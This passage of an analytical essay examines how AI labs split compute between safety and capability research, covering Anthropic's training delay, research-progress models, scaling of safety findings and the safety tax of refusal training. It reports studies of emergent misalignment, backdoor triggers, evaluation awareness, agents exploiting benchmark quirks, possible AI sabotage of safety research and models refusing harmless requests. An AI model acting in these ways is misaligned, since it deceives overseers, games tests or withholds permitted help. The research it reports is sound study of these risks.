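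Anthropic's delay was longer and, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei describes these measures as voluntary, unilateral first steps towards the legislation he wants.

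The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland says the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because the rest of the research didn't stop. Denain and Wu found that the training runs behind released models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If Anthropic's spending is similar, it could postpone one such run and continue nearly all its other work. It could also use the idle chips for experiments that improve the January run.

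In the same model, the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

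Anthropic's security and alignment teams gained time from the delay, but it is unclear whether they also gained compute. If the chips left idle by the delay went to capability experiments, safety's share of research compute may not have risen. To tell, outsiders would need a December figure to compare with July's.

Anthropic had given investors little reason to expect even the November delay. In October it filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay went further than that, but if the forecasters are right, Anthropic lost very little of its lead.

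### What it costs to double safety's share

When the lab in the earlier example doubles safety's share from 6% to 12% at the expense of capability research, capability compute falls from 94 to 88, or by 6.4%. Progress should slow by less than that, because it also depends on researchers' labour, which hasn't changed. One simple model is

progress = A × L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour (including the help that AI gives), C is the compute for capability research, and A is a constant. If L stays fixed, the new rate of progress as a fraction of the old one is

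(88/94)^0.45 ≈ 0.97

Progress slows by about 3%, so a year's worth of advances takes about 11 days longer. The delay is a little shorter if some of the safety work also advances capability.

If the same formula held for safety research, doubling its compute with the same staff would speed it up by about 37% (a factor of 2^0.45). Safety would gain a far larger percentage than capability would lose because it starts with so little compute. The gain could easily be smaller, though, because extra chips may add less to research that needs less compute.

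The discussion so far assumes that chips for safety work come from capability research. A lab could also take them from serving customers, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models which of the two it should draw on.

### Where the exponent comes from

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the formula to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt was considering a report that Anthropic's model Mythos had made the company's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI help but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the models were helping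 that much.

A guess from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits the same exponents. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggested that overall progress would probably double once AI had made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If compute doesn't change, that requires 3.5^a = 2, so the exponent on labour, a, is about 0.55. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates are informal and may not be independent.

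The argument over the formula began with the question of why Anthropic had sped up. METR spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to help from AI and wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

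Tadepalli objects that this gives compute too little credit. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a lab whose staff become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute as well. Suppose that AI makes labour K times as productive and the lab responds by using K times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

and, counting in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is really the joint effect of the two, AI's own contribution falls to 44% of the speed-up.

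METR's figure could survive if Anthropic expanded its research compute much less than this. If compute grew only by K^x, labour's share of the joint gain would be

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

This reaches 80% when x is about 0.3, so a doubling of researchers' productivity would have led Anthropic to add only about 24% more compute. That could happen if extra chips were very expensive or slow to arrive. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli doubts that a frontier lab would adjust so slowly, because labs presumably reconsider their compute allocation every month.

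Anthropic's spending is evidence against another defence of METR's figure, which gives labour an exponent of 0.9 and compute only 0.1. A firm that combines inputs according to such a formula, and can buy as much of each as it likes at the market price, will spend on each in proportion to its exponent. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and at most $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. Even if all $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, compute's exponent would be 4.1/7.0, or about 0.59.

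That calculation has weak points too. The total may leave out some of the stock that staff receive. And if good researchers are so scarce that Anthropic can't hire as many as it wants, they may contribute more than their share of the spending implies.

The disagreement hardly matters for a small shift towards safety, but it matters a great deal for a large one, as the table shows. The second row shows a lab that raises safety from 6% to 25% of research compute. The third uses an invented example from Dean and Larsen, in which capability work falls from 66% to 20% of all compute and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

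| Capability compute | Slowdown if the exponent is 0.10 | If it is 0.45 | If it is 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 94 to 88 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| From 94 to 75 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| From 66 to 20 | 11% | 42% | 51% |

The formula may also be wrong, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, at a rate that changes smoothly. If researchers have more ideas than they can test, losing 6.4% of their chips could slow them by nearly 6.4%. Barlark reports that one Anthropic researcher interviewed by METR complained of being "bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But METR foresaw no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. That could mean that extra compute adds little, in which case safety could take some with almost no loss of capability. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can just get more compute.

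Outsiders will find it hard to determine how labs divide compute between safety and capability, or whether they can change the split. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

### Staff, ideas and contracts

The 3% estimate holds labour fixed, but a lab that wanted to double its safety research would probably move people as well as chips. If capability research lost 6.4% of its staff and compute, the formula would predict a 6.4% slowdown, since the two exponents add up to one. Safety research would double instead of growing by 37%. However, a specialist in training efficiency may take months to become useful in interpretability.

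When AI agents write the code and run the experiments, much of a lab's research labour runs on its chips. Taking chips from capability research may then take labour from it too, which would push the slowdown above 3%. Agents also make safety research easier to expand, because a lab can give a safety team more agents much faster than it can hire people.

But the agents need good projects to work on. Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute spending in 2025 would have been about $246 million, enough for more than 13,000 projects like its $18,000 experiment with agents as safety researchers. People would struggle to think of that many good ones. Training large models uses compute much faster, so the shortage of ideas will limit safety teams that do such training far less than others.

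Contracts mostly limit how fast a lab's total compute can change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so it keeps the chips for years. Anthropic has made similar commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's S-1, which also describes plans for Anthropic's own data centres. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals probably count different obligations.

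These contracts don't stop a lab from giving safety a larger share of its compute. The lab has to pay for the chips anyway, so using an hour of compute for safety means giving up only what another team would have done with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. If they left, Anthropic would have spare chips that safety researchers could use with little loss to other teams, but it would also be short of money and under pressure to use those chips to win the customers back.

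Some chips are also harder to reassign than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A developer may not control those chips closely enough to switch them to research. Anthropic's own fleet includes Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which plausibly made up more than half of the fleet at the end of 2025. A safety team whose software runs only on Nvidia chips can't use spare Trainium2 chips until someone adapts the code.

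## Does safety research need a frontier model to study?

The strongest reason to think that labs produce safety and capability jointly is that both kinds of work use the same trained model. If the best safety research requires the best model, a lab has to build the capability before it can do the research.

### Anthropic's case for the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic accepted that researchers might in principle learn what they need from small models, but thought they couldn't in practice, because large models differ from small ones in kind and sometimes change abruptly as they grow.

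Anthropic also had more specific reasons to study large models. Many of the worst problems might arise only in models close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge decide. Researchers worried about future models also need to know how problems and fixes change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need compelling evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to get only from large models.

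Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off. Safety research at the frontier might hasten dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

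*The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plans, says the company's safety work relies "in large part" on access to frontier technology, so a shortage of compute or a botched pretraining run would set back safety research too.

By September 2026, Amodei was using much the same premise to argue for slowing down. He called current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment.

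### Access, training and advancing

The claim that safety research needs a frontier model can mean that researchers need access to one, that their own lab needs to have trained it, or that the lab needs to keep building stronger ones. Needing access doesn't imply needing to keep building, though people often infer one from the other. Studying a model doesn't use it up. If a lab stopped training today, its safety researchers could still be running experiments on its best model in two years. They would need a stronger model only when they had learned most of what they could from this one, or when they wanted to study a problem it doesn't have.

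If one lab stops training more capable models while its rivals continue, its best model will no longer be a frontier model, and new problems may appear in models that only the rivals can study. If every lab stopped, the newest existing model would remain at the frontier. The need for access can therefore give one lab a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it gives the industry as a whole no reason to go faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that a pause by one lab would change who leads but accomplish much less than a pause by all of them.

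Keeping up with the frontier can also make it move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to lead makes other companies race too, and that a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that a lab that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

Of Anthropic's original reasons for advancing, the strongest is the need for evidence about dangerous future models, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. But it only supports building stronger models at some point, without favouring doing so quickly. Another drawback is that getting this evidence requires building the models people are afraid of.

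A lab that trains its own model has the finished weights, the training data, variants with less safety training, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It can also change the training method and train again. A lab can share most of this, as the K2 Team did with its data and code. Outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, and Amodei's plan gives them access like an employee's so that they can assess training methods as well as finished models. Outsiders therefore don't need to train a strong model themselves, as long as somebody else trains one and shares it.

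### What carries over from small models

Whether safety researchers need access to a frontier model is an empirical question. They wouldn't need one if everything they learned from small models also held for large ones.

One clear exception is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express violent or power-seeking views on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, compared the two, and then repeated the experiment with a different random seed. Only two models became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models showed almost no effect, so a researcher who tested only those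 would have concluded that fine-tuning on insecure code was fairly harmless.

The result depended on the training material, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, the larger ones more so (the correlation with size was 0.90). A researcher with a small model could have discovered that version of the problem but would have underestimated its severity.

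Remedies have a better record of carrying over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents worked on models with roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. So the larger models had at most about 33 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code.

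Methods transferred less well to a production model in Anthropic's experiment with agents researching weak supervision, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The stronger of the experiment's two models had only 4 billion parameters. The agents' best method, found on chat tasks, closed 94% of the performance gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale.

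Anthropic also warned that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they are given. Chen and colleagues similarly found that methods their agents tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise. The methods that did carry over had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Some failures of transfer may therefore come from narrow testing and have little to do with the size of the model.

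Trends measured on a few models can mislead too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models' awareness of being tested rises smoothly with size. The measurement used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is being tested. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested more sizes within each model family and found no such trend. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then only partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. The probe may have missed a signal in the low-scoring models, but either way the small models were a poor guide to the larger ones.

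Some interpretability techniques scale better than others. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four pairs. The strongest effect of altering a single attention head, one of the many components that move information between parts of a text, was weaker in the larger model of every pair. Swapping internal activity between runs of a model remained informative up to 72 billion parameters.

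### Measuring how safety scales

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, argues that such findings seem to conflict because people treat alignment as one property. Canale proposes measuring each risk separately. Let B be the effort that a given method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that

B = a × N^α

where a and α differ from risk to risk. If α is less than 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model.

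Canale tested this in a preregistered study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For truthfulness, α was −0.05, so large models needed about as much correction as small ones. For risky attitudes that models express about themselves, α was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needs about three times as much correction (10^0.48). For sycophancy, α was 0.89, but that estimate was too uncertain to classify.

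The last test used a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Canale removed it with 128 to 256 training examples when the trigger was known. Safety training that didn't target the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes.

Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of such terms, estimates from small models will be too low for large ones. The slope that a researcher measures at any size is an average of the exponents, weighted by how much each term contributes at that size. It changes according to

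dα_measured / d ln N = Var(α)

where Var(α) is the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance can't be negative, so the measured slope can only stay the same or rise.

In an invented example, effort is 0.99 × N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, with N = 1 for the smallest model. At that size the measured exponent is 0.51, and the faster-growing term is easy to miss because it makes up only 1% of the total. The exponent rises to 1.0 at N = 100, where the two terms are about equal, and to 1.49 at N = 10,000. In Canale's data, the local slopes for truthfulness and risky attitudes also rose towards 1 among the larger models, but Canale makes no claim about the frontier.

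*aiXamine* (2026) concludes from comparisons within open model families that a model has to reach a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, but that the training method matters more than size alone. The need for a minimum size is a good reason to study large models, though not necessarily the largest.

### Working from outside a frontier lab

Schreiber and Goldstein work at a university and did most of their study on models that other people had trained and released. They saved checkpoints every few steps and found that they could usually prevent the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by stopping the training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers checkpoints. Instead they made each training step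 smaller by cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, so they can do almost none of their work on closed models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) covers models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and leaves open whether its findings hold for production models, whose internals its authors couldn't inspect. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) covers models of 3 billion to 4 billion parameters and warns that the patterns may not hold above 70 billion. Closed weights can't fully explain why these studies used such small models, since anyone can download open models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Many outside researchers presumably lack the chips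 to experiment on those larger models.

*Position* (2025) proposes a law requiring frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, on the grounds that safety methods transfer from small models to large ones. These smaller models would help people develop remedies like those of Chen and colleagues, but would do little to help them study faults that appear only above 200 billion parameters.

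Anthropic does some of its safety research on open models, and noted in April 2026 that every project in its Fellows programme used them. But Chen and colleagues, whose work came out of that programme, finished by having agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. An outside team could have run this experiment too, but only if Anthropic had given it access to the checkpoint. Anthropic reports that within 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the agents had closed 65% of the model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The test covered only the ten faults that the agents were trying to fix, so it doesn't show that alignment in general takes so little time and data.

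### Stronger models as researchers

A frontier model can also do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment, which has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, stronger models would speed up safety research even if older models were just as good to study, and a lab would have a reason to keep advancing capabilities.

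Chen and colleagues offer some support for this. They gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method for reducing one of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

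The agents also had benchmarks to aim at, and capability researchers usually have better ones. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A model that speeds up safety research may therefore help capability research even more.

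Suppose dangerous capabilities are T months away at the current pace, and stronger models would multiply the speed of safety research by a and of capability research by b. With those models, dangerous capabilities arrive after T/b months, by which time the lab has done aT/b months' worth of safety research at the old speed. The lab gets more safety research done in time only if a is greater than b. If T is 24, a is 3 and b is 4, it gets 18 months' worth instead of 24. But if rivals will speed up capability research by b whatever the lab does, refusing to use stronger models only lowers a.

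### Which research will AI speed up first?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most kinds of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. It rates five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up sooner. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from three AI models, weighted 5 to 3. The table averages the scores across the five areas of each type.

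| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
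| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Feedback accounts for most of the gap between the averages, which would shrink from 1.24 to 0.08 without that factor. Someone who makes training more efficient can measure the gain, while someone working on alignment theory often can't tell whether they have made progress. Safety research's main advantage is that it needs less compute, so extra AI labour helps it more. But the compute factor would need a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5 to close the gap.

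The averages also hide some overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, compared with 5.37 for improvements to pretraining algorithms, which depend heavily on compute. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

One commenter objected that future models will handle tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months. Capability researchers will then have to measure performance on very long tasks, which will slow every experiment, while much alignment research will still consist of short tasks. That seems plausible, but it couldn't reverse the forecast at the current weights, because capability research would stay slightly ahead even if every safety area scored 10 for short tasks and every capability area scored 1. The weights are guesses, and the author, who spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

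A lab can also influence the order by deciding who uses a new model first. The forecast's author suggests that a company could spend a month applying each new model to safety research before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of this. During the wait, the new model can raise a without raising b. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself, for a total wait of 84 days. Longer waits would give safety researchers a longer head start, but the lab would lose ground to any rival that didn't wait.

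## Does training a model to behave safely make it more or less capable?

Safety fine-tuning changes the same weights that a model uses to write code and do mathematics, so it can affect capability directly. In this section, a model's safety means how rarely it gives harmful answers or, in the part on training data, how little dangerous knowledge and skill it has.

### How safety fine-tuning works

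The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions. The resulting model was called InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 examples. Labs now often use millions of examples, many of them synthetic, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

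The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In the last step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to maximise

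score − β × drift + γ × fit

Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this step. Fit measures how well the model still predicts pretraining text. The lab chooses β and γ, which limit how much the model can change to raise its score.

None of this is specific to safety. If a lab replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, the same loop trains reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason in this way, as Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, recount, and then ran a further round of reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek's algorithm has the model answer the same problem several times. Each answer gets an advantage,

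advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Researchers now use this algorithm for safety training too.

Preference data can serve both safety and capability training. A contractor may prefer an answer because it is more accurate or because it is less offensive, and the reward model combines both reasons in one number. The mix therefore depends partly on the instructions a lab gives its contractors.

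For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, this training added less than 2% to the compute used to train GPT-3. The supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

### Losses and gains in InstructGPT

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

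InstructGPT's gains in safety were more mixed. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had mainly taught the model to follow instructions, which makes a model safer with some users and more dangerous with others.

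InstructGPT also got worse on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of common sense (HellaSwag) and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use models that were more capable but less aligned.

OpenAI reduced the performance losses on every test by training the model on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which is the last term in the formula. This didn't make contractors like the model's answers less. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. The size of the loss therefore depended on a setting that OpenAI could choose, as one would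 expect with variable proportions.

The effect also depends on the model's size. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF made small models worse on standard tests but made large ones better. Someone who had studied only small models would have expected a loss at every size.

### Did human feedback speed up commercial AI?

Safety training can also advance capability by making a model easier to sell, because the lab can spend the revenue on more chips and researchers. Benchmarks don't measure this effect. Critics of RLHF argue that safety researchers advanced capability in this way when they helped make ChatGPT possible.

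Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that simpler methods, such as having a model imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small share of the field's progress, because they made up a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

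Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt. And he thought researchers needed RLHF to work on harder problems, because more ambitious safety methods such as debate use the same components.

One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that other things mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for many more people to try, and the public hadn't appreciated how much models had improved since GPT-3.

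OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the newer model's advantage real but modest. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The commenter pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved too badly to be a viable product and seemed to have had no RLHF, though the claim about its training was a guess by someone outside the company.

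The two sides disagreed less than they first seemed to. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted an effect of that size and estimated that it would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. The commenter thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks.

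Another commenter applied the argument from inevitability to RLHF's benefits. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who did it first can't take credit for those benefits either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. That is fair, but it also applies to the acceleration of capabilities, so the case for RLHF depends on its benefits being larger than the harm from that acceleration. Christiano added that studying RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment work, and that researchers should show how a project addresses a real failure.

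### The safety tax in reasoning models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same kind of loss in models that reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned three open models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same base model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. The answers in one dataset, DirectRefusal, contain short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, begin with long reasoning.

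To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. To measure capability, they used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B: GPQA score | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1-32B: harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B: GPQA score | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
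| DeepSeek 32B: harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B: GPQA score | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| LIMO 32B: harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Before reasoning training, the base model scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Reasoning training therefore raised capability and lowered safety in all three models. DirectRefusal then erased the entire GPQA gain, returning one model to exactly the base model's score and lowering the other two below it.

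Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and capability seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but in their results its size can vary a great deal. Training s1.1-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by about 0.24 points for each point by which it reduced harmful answers. Going from SafeChain's level of safety to DirectRefusal's lowered the score by about 0.54 points for each further point. The capability loss per point of safety was therefore larger at the higher level of safety, although the two datasets differ in kind and may not lie on a single trade-off curve.

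With LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points and made the model no safer, which points to a poor method rather than a trade-off between safety and capability. With DeepSeek 32B, SafeChain lowered the score by only one point but made the model only slightly safer. The scores fit a version of GPQA with 198 questions, so one point is two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek 32B would have written.

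Some of the loss in capability probably comes from the style of the training data. A model trained on 1,000 examples of very short reasoning may learn to reason briefly about everything, including science problems. The safety training also included no science or mathematics to maintain those skills. The average score of s1.1-32B on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after training with DirectRefusal. That training took ten minutes on eight chips, so compute is a poor guide to how much this kind of safety work changes capability.

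The measure of safety is also crude. One test question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and Huang and colleagues count a correct answer as a violation of the safety rules, though many people would consider it an ordinary translation. A model can score well partly by refusing requests it has no good reason to refuse, and GPQA doesn't measure that loss of helpfulness.

### Methods that reduce the tax

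Researchers disagree about whether a tax is inevitable, and some have built the answer into the definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves the matter open. If J₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J₁ its performance afterwards, then

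safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

A model that reasons as well as before, or better, has a tax of zero. This definition has its own drawback because it counts gains as zero. If a method lowers one model's score by five points and raises another's by five, the average tax is 2.5 points even though the average change is zero.

The survey reports that the most effective remedy in one early comparison was model merging, which combines a model's weights from before and after safety training. A small loss remained. The lab can choose the share given to each set of weights, much as it can choose γ in InstructGPT.

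Other methods try to protect the abilities that safety training might damage. RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). R1-ACT instead trains on examples in which the model explicitly draws on what it already knows about safety. Researchers disagree on how long the reasoning in such examples should be. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, whereas Huang and colleagues found that their dataset with short reasoning did far more damage. The results may differ because the short reasoning in Huang's dataset was also nearly identical in every example.

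*SAVeR²* trains a model to reason about safety using the same kind of reinforcement learning that labs use for mathematics. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to consider, as it reasons, whether a request is safe. The method then selects moderately difficult training questions and rewards the model on several criteria that a program can check.

Moderate difficulty is useful because of the way DeepSeek's algorithm compares answers. If a model handles a question well every time, or badly every time, all the answers in the group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a simple pass or fail with a pass rate of p, the variance of the scores is

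p × (1 − p)

which is greatest when p is one half. A method called Hair also uses this algorithm and pays special attention to how hard each example is. The survey lists it among those that reduce the tax without removing it entirely.

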